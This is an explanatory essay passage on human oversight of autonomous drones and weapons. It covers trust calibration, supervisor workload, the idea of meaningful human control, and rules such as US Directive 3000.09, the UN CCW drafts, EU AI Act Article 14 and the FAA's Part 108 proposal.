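The way software presents a proposal also matters. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) tested this with ten military pilots in a helicopter simulator. Each pilot had three drones, and ground units sometimes asked to borrow one. The pilot either worked out how to fit the request into the mission, chose from several unranked plans, or received a single recommended plan to accept or change. The simulation stopped without warning during each mission, and the pilot marked the drones' positions on an empty map.

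| | Manual | Several plans | One recommended plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response time | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in recalled drone positions (higher is worse) | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

More automation made the pilots faster, but the single recommendation left them less aware of where their drones were. Roth and Schulte say the results are not significant, so these are only trends, and a faster response isn't necessarily a better one. With the single recommendation, pilots also drew larger areas of uncertainty around the drones, so they seemed to realise that they knew less. Offering several plans kept most of the time savings without the loss of awareness, although pilots found it the most work.

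### Warning people about misplaced trust

A system could also try to detect when a supervisor trusts it too much or too little. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for this, built around a language model. It estimates the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness on the same scale and subtracts one from the other:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

If the gap is larger than a chosen threshold in either direction, the person receives a warning. With an illustrative threshold of 0.1, a supervisor whose trust is 0.9 in a drone whose trustworthiness is 0.75 would get a warning about over-trust, while one whose trust is 0.8 would not. A lower threshold catches smaller mismatches, which suits dangerous work, but it will also produce more false alarms because both estimates contain errors.

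Trust is the harder of the two to estimate. Williams and colleagues have not yet tested their trust models in a warning display. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust their behaviour shows, so a system based on questionnaires could warn the wrong people.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoided this problem by watching what people did. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked marked places for potholes, either by examining a photograph themselves or by leaving the check to the drone's software. The software was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. Some participants also received a warning if they chose the software when they could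 have done better themselves, and had already made that mistake at least once in the previous two places. The warning was a red sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| | No warning | Written warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual inspections, good weather | 15% | 17% |
| Manual inspections, bad weather | 22% | 63% |
| Correct results, bad weather | 60% | 72% |

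Participants without warnings didn't change their behaviour despite the reliability indicator and the obvious storm. The written message had the largest effect. Only the group that received it inspected by hand significantly more often in bad weather than the group without warnings. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked because it mentioned the participant's choice, whereas the other warnings only signalled that something was wrong.

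The difference in correct results was not statistically significant. But participants who inspected by hand in the bad weather were right about 88% of the time, so the rise in manual inspections from 22% to 63% should have raised the share of correct results from about 58% to 74%, which is close to what happened. The warning probably improved results, but the groups of 28 and 29 people were too small to confirm it. Participants who got the written warning also scored significantly higher on a measure of how well they distinguished potholes from clear road. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants, who had flown off course and run out of time.

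The main drawback was the extra time, since Okamura and Yamada expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10. They did not test warnings about under-trust. Their experiment couldn't produce false alarms about over-trust, because they set the software's reliability themselves and programmed the warnings to match. A real drone would have to estimate how much the weather had affected it. If it could do this well, requiring a manual inspection might be simpler than warning the supervisor after she had chosen the automatic one.

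Warnings that appear only when needed have an advantage over a constant display. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring such information can increase a person's workload.

### Practising with failures

Training can also prepare supervisors for a machine's mistakes. The crashes in Volvo's experiment suggest that telling people about these mistakes isn't always enough, and experiencing a failure may work better. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others. More checking makes a correct override possible but doesn't guarantee one.

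People also respond more quickly after their first few requests to take over. Earlier research had found this, so Andersson and Othman gave each participant two practice requests.

Failure training takes time and can make supervisors too suspicious. Trainers have to include more failures than occur in normal work, or trainees would hardly see any. If a drone fails on one practice approach in five but on only one real approach in 500, its supervisor may expect too many failures and reverse good decisions. In the worked example, an increase in wrong reversals from 1% to 5% raises the break-even ratio from about 1 to 4.9. Trainers should therefore also teach the real failure rate and include normal approaches that look alarming, so that supervisors learn when not to intervene.

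### Several supervisors and many aircraft

A company can also give its supervisors more time by letting them share the work. Zhang and colleagues describe an m:N arrangement, in which m operators jointly supervise N aircraft. Suppose two supervisors are each busy 60% of the time, and any emergency goes to whichever is free. If their busy periods are independent, both are busy only 36% of the time, so an emergency is less likely to wait. This advantage shrinks when one event, such as a gust of wind, keeps both busy at once.

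The supervisor who takes over also has to work out where the drone is and what it is doing. Ruff and Calhoun describe a display that helps by zooming out from one drone's camera view to an overview and then in to another's. The display improved people's decisions about where to point the second camera. But the fully automatic version took 7.5 seconds, longer than the 6.1 seconds available in the earlier example of a drone flying towards an obstacle. In an emergency, the new supervisor should order the drone to hover before studying the surroundings.

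Little is known about how people share control of drones. In the NASA co-authored experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, participants worked alone and never passed a drone to anyone else. Participants who trusted automation more wanted it to do more of the flying, delivery and return, but the experiment measured only preferences. Participants clearly preferred automation for every stage except the delivery itself, when the drone was close to people's homes.

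Evidence from a delivery company suggests that one person can supervise far more aircraft. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots from Wing in the company's simulator. Wing helped design the study. The pilots supervised 25 to 30 drones in flight in one session and 80 to 100 in another, while dealing with approaching crewed aircraft and bad weather. Their workload did not differ significantly between the sessions, and their situational awareness was good throughout.

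Adams and colleagues overstate their result when they say it debunks the theory that supervising more drones harms performance. Data from six pilots can't rule out a moderate effect, and the session with more drones always came second, after the pilots had gained practice. The job also differs from inspecting balconies, because Wing's drones handle most unexpected events themselves. The pilots watch the airspace and weather and can pause operations, and pausing 100 drones may take no more work than pausing 30.

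Supervising drones individually gets harder as their number grows. *FleetScape* (2026) tested pilots who supervised inspection drones on a three-dimensional map in mixed reality. The pilots' scores for noticing the drones' status fell from 0.88 with five drones to 0.59 with ten. Average workload rose from 4.17 with five drones to 6.33 with 15, and each drone completed fewer inspections.

Slower vehicles don't necessarily solve the problem. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for one person to supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes on each every hour. That would fill the hour and leave no time for an emergency. The review adds that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship.

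### Dividing the decisions of the four inspection drones

For the supervisor in the van, the best arrangement differs from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Arrangement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping before a collision | Neither consent nor veto | She may have less than two seconds |
| Choosing what to do when the link fails | Neither at the time, but she sets the fallback before take-off | She can't reach the drone |
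| Following an approved route six metres from a wall | Neither, but she can order a hover at any time | Errors are rare and the drone has room to stop |
| Approaching a plain brick wall with no balcony | Veto | The drone is usually right, and she has time to object |
| Approaching glass or an occupied balcony | Consent | A collision could injure someone, and waiting costs little |
| Starting work on another building, such as a school | Consent | She may know something that the software doesn't |

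The software should ask for consent near glass even when its confidence estimate is high, because it may not recognise glass. The company can mark glass fronts and balconies on the map before the flight. The software's confidence estimates should only add to the cases that need consent. A fixed rule also helps the supervisor remember which arrangement applies.

Suppose that, of the 120 decisions an hour, 12 need her consent and take 20 seconds each, 60 go ahead unless she vetoes them and take a five-second glance each, and the rest need no attention. (These figures are also illustrative.) She would spend nine minutes an hour on decisions instead of 40. The remaining time lets her respond to emergencies, but also makes it easier to stop paying attention. She could therefore judge every approach by one drone herself for ten minutes in each session, with a clear label on the screen to show that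 the arrangement has changed.

The company should compare flight recordings with the operator's decisions and count both the drone's errors that she missed and its good decisions that she reversed. If she often refuses safe approaches to the wall, a clearer picture of it may help her more than another warning.

She also needs enough notice to use her veto. If she might still be making a 20-second decision about another drone, and needs up to 20 seconds to judge the new approach, the notice should last at least 40 seconds. The drone can send it while finishing the previous stretch of wall, so no flying time is lost. The countdown should start only once the ground station confirms that the notice is on her screen. If the link fails before the countdown ends, the drone should stay on its route.

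## What makes human control meaningful

A company can require a supervisor's consent before a drone approaches a balcony and still give her no real control. If requests reach her faster than she can judge them, she will approve requests she hasn't looked at.

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments still haven't agreed on a definition. Roughly, it means that people's judgement shapes what a machine does, and that someone who understands the machine can answer for the results. A stop button can help, but a person may not have time to press it, or may have no way of knowing that she should.

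### Two conditions

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this rough idea into two conditions. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done anything else. On this theory, responsibility depends on whether the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Applied to machines, the theory allows a person to have control without being able to intervene at every moment.

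The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test this is to ask whether the system would behave differently if a fact that ought to matter changed. If the supervisor wants her drones to keep away from people, a drone should turn back when a resident steps onto the balcony. If it carries on, it fails the condition, even if she is watching it.

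The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. An inspection company could easily fail this condition. Its engineers may know that the drones' range sensor misses glass but not which buildings the drones visit, while the supervisor knows the buildings but not the sensor's limitation. Neither would know enough to meet the condition, even though together they have the necessary knowledge.

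Neither condition has a threshold. No machine responds to every relevant fact, and people disagree about whose reasons count when the company wants its photograph and the resident wants her privacy. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for showing that it is good enough.

### Approving a target every few seconds

Suppose software proposes a target every five seconds, and a weapon fires only if a supervisor approves. This is a consent arrangement, and it requires the supervisor to make 720 decisions an hour.

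It does badly on tracking. One of the trucks on her screen may be an ambulance. She would refuse to attack it if she knew, but she can't find out in five seconds, so the weapon treats an ambulance as it would a truck. If the software recognises ambulances reliably, the weapon may still respond to the reason for sparing them, but her approval contributes nothing to that.

The first person to consider under the tracing condition is the operator, because she approved the strike. She meets the condition only if she understood how the software goes wrong. If she also could not slow the requests down, the commander who set the pace is a better candidate, provided that the commander understood how that pace would affect her judgement.

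Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person a system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources were anonymous, and the Israeli military disputed the account, saying that its analysts examine targets independently.

Even governments that want few limits on autonomous weapons accept that human approval can be meaningless. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgement. The delegation then argued that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation", and some weapons that nobody can stop are examples that support this claim.

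### A weapon that nobody can recall

Suppose a commander launches a weapon against enemy warships and can't contact it afterwards. It attacks only ships with a type of radar that no civilian vessel carries. It stays inside a marked square of open sea, strikes at most once, and destroys itself after 20 minutes.

The commander cannot override the weapon, but each limit on it puts one of her reasons into effect. The radar type distinguishes warships from ferries, and allowing only one strike limits the harm from a mistake. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. This commander doesn't know exactly either, but she knows the place to within a few kilometres and the time to within 20 minutes, and she can decide whether that is precise enough.

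The limits protect people only as long as the facts behind them stay true. To be confident that no civilian ship will be close to the target, she has to consider ships that could enter the square after launch:

distance to check beyond the square = speed of the fastest civilian ship × time since she last checked

At 15 metres per second, or about 29 knots, a ship covers 18 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the weapon were active for only two minutes and she launched it immediately after checking, she would need to look 1.8 kilometres beyond the square. Shortening the mission therefore gives her more control, even though she still can't intervene.

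This weapon can meet both conditions better than the one whose supervisor approves every strike, but it can't respond to reasons that arise after launch. If the enemy crew surrendered or started rescuing survivors from another ship, a working override would let the commander call off the attack. An override is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control, but it becomes more valuable the longer a machine operates and the more its surroundings can change. The inspection supervisor faces a milder version of this problem when she chooses a drone's fallback before take-off.

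The argument also depends on tight limits. If the same weapon could attack "any vehicle" in a city for a week, its commander would know almost nothing about what it would do.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Rules differ on whether a person must be able to stop the machine at all:

| Rule | What it covers | Must a person be able to stop the system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US military weapons | Only for some types of weapon |
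| UN experts' draft (December 2025) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not if the weapon can deactivate or destroy itself |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk civilian AI, but not directly the software that flies a drone | Yes |
| Part 108 (proposed) | US civil drones beyond the operator's sight | Yes, but by giving orders rather than by flying manually |

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh report that US officials avoided the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input.

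Human control can be direct, such as the ability to override a machine's decision, or indirect, which comes from good grounds for trusting how the machine will perform. The directive relies heavily on indirect control, through software checks, realistic trials and training. It also requires some direct control. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

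The 2023 directive defines one category of autonomous weapon that comes close to having an effective override. Operators of an "operator-supervised" weapon can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition includes the time condition, since a weapon whose override works too late wouldn't qualify. But the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt.

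The directive sets no minimum time for judging a target. The weapon that nobody can recall would need senior review. The one that proposes a target every five seconds would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person formally selects each target, and semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from that review. Officials would therefore look less closely at the weapon that involves weaker human judgement. Its users would still have to obey the laws of war and the directive's general rule on judgement, but commanders could dispute what level of judgement is "appropriate".

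### The UN talks

International negotiators have tried to be more specific. Since 2024, a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked governments whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target.

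The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group GGE on LAWS, implies that they can. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should be able to destroy or disable itself, so the sea weapon in the example could comply without an override. The weapon also shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the attack. That rule protects tracking, because limits set at launch are useless if the software can rewrite them.

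The draft addresses the hurried supervisor less directly. It calls for states to reduce automation bias, provide understandable displays and train operators in what the weapon can and can't do, but these measures don't guarantee her more than five seconds.

A later draft from July 2026 kept detailed measures on human judgement and control but dropped a limit that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered essential. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A commander may be right to target the bus at launch, but it may have returned to civilian service by the time the weapon arrives, whereas a tank remains a military object.

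The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because the law protects soldiers once they are wounded or surrender. A weapon that can't recognise when this happens would keep attacking them.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but they didn't all interpret it the same way. Turkey put on record, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants much more. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful control, and that users need a functional understanding of their weapons. This is close to the tracing condition.

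In November 2026 a conference of the treaty's members extended the talks by two years. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons in the meantime, but the detailed measures on human control remain recommendations.

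### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. She should also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control, which for a drone can't simply mean cutting the motors.

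Article 14 also names automation bias, and the system's design should help overseers remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. This is a modest requirement, given that many drivers in Volvo's experiment had learned about their car's limits and still waited for it to brake. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor could use that clause to argue that eight drones are too many, but the act doesn't specify a maximum number.

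Article 14 has little direct effect on drones. The act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out armed drones. Civil drones also fall largely outside Article 14. Where AI is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by certain transport laws, only a few of the act's provisions apply, and Article 14 isn't one of them. Those laws include the EU's main aviation regulation as it applies to uncrewed aircraft.

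Instead, Article 108 of the act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes future aviation rules on AI safety components. So Article 14 may influence how engineers have to design an inspection drone's obstacle avoidance, but only through those later rules. But the act treats software that identifies people in a police drone's video as high-risk because of its purpose, so Article 14 would probably apply to that software even though it runs on an aircraft.

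### The proposed US rule for civil drones

The Part 108 proposal from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes another approach to human control. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

The proposal assumes that software will do the flying. It calls for "simplified user interaction", in which a person gives high-level orders, such as to change route or land, but doesn't steer. Each organisation would have an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators to oversee the flights. Coordinators wouldn't need a pilot's licence. One coordinator could oversee several aircraft, and the proposal doesn't set a single maximum for everyone.

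Losing manual control may make little difference to a coordinator with ten aircraft, who can hardly fly one of them by hand, but it leaves her no way to bypass navigation software that has failed. A flexible limit on the number of aircraft per coordinator makes sense because some jobs need much less attention than others. But it requires somebody to measure how many aircraft a coordinator can handle in an emergency, and a company that wants to save on staff has a reason to overestimate that number.

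The proposal would also make people outside the company depend on these drones. According to AVweb, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to give way to Part 108 drones, though not near airports, for example. The US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The final rule could change the proposal's details. It was still under review four days before its deadline of 7 December 2026.

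### How war weakens control in Ukraine

In Ukraine, human control of drones can erode quickly when an enemy tries to break it, most directly by jamming. Many attack drones lose their radio link on the last stretch, where they fly low and close to enemy transmitters. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

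In one common version, the operator selects a target on the video and software flies the drone the rest of the way. Under the US directive, such a drone would generally count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer call off the attack. If the drone has 500 metres left to fly at 20 metres per second, it arrives in 25 seconds, during which a pedestrian can walk nearly 40 metres. The operator keeps a good deal of control if she can see that nobody is within that distance of the target, but much less in a crowded street.

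Besides using autonomy, both armies counter jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the operator's commands without radio. The operator can steer until impact, but the fibre can break or snag, and its length limits the drone's range.

The number of targets is a separate problem. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security website, describes a Ukrainian AI platform called Avengers that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but the piece warns that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they can't properly evaluate.

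At that rate, a new target appears every 50 seconds, day and night, too fast for one person to check. If each check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people on 40-hour weeks. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether analysts can properly check the targets. That depends on how many analysts the army assigns, whether they have other evidence to check against, and what happens to the queue on the day of a large attack.

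Danger to the operators also pushes armies towards autonomy. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week while Russia's elite drone unit was hunting them. Many frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength. These wartime figures are hard to verify. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to move drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. Flying remotely could keep people in control, but it makes them rely on a longer communications chain.

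The military case is strongest for defence against other machines. According to the same piece, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Suppose that 30 attack drones pass within range in one minute, and a supervisor needs five seconds to approve each interception. She can approve 12, and the other 18 get through. Requiring her approval would then lead to deaths, while a wrong interception in an area closed to other aircraft would usually destroy only a machine. The Patriot shootings show that this depends on keeping crewed aircraft away or identifying them reliably.

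This case is harder to make for attacks on people or vehicles, where waiting may do less harm and a mistake may kill civilians. The Cipher Brief similarly recommends that armed forces keep human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions, and state for each type of mission where people have control and what they are giving up in speed and safety. It also argues that accountability can't rest on an operator's last click under fire.

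### Who takes the blame

After an accident, though, people often look first at the last click. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

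One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The light misled the operators into thinking the valve was shut, and they made the serious mistake of reducing the flow of emergency cooling water.

The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits the argument. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had working brakes and a clear duty to watch the road, so she wasn't fully a scapegoat. But Uber had removed the second crew member and switched off the car's own emergency braking, and no court punished anyone for those choices. The supervisor who approves a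 target every five seconds would fit the argument better, because the records would show that she approved every strike but might not show that she had no time to look.

Naming a responsible person in advance still has benefits. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of research on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) warn of "organised irresponsibility" if armed forces don't define who is accountable. A person who knows she will have to answer for a system has a reason to demand test results and refuse a reckless deployment. Naming her also gives victims someone to question. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) go further and suggest that a senior commander could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including what nobody could predict.

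Elish's argument is a good reason to choose that person carefully. Blaming someone who couldn't have changed the outcome doesn't make the next accident less likely, and it relieves the people who could have changed it of responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens propose someone senior who accepts the role willingly and can refuse to use the weapon. A junior operator usually can't turn down the role or refuse to use the weapon.

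Whoever decides that one supervisor will watch eight inspection drones instead of four should answer for the workload. The supervisor can fairly answer for what she controls, such as whether she was watching television. Part 108's operations supervisor could fill the senior role, but only if given the authority to ground the fleet when there aren't enough people to watch it.
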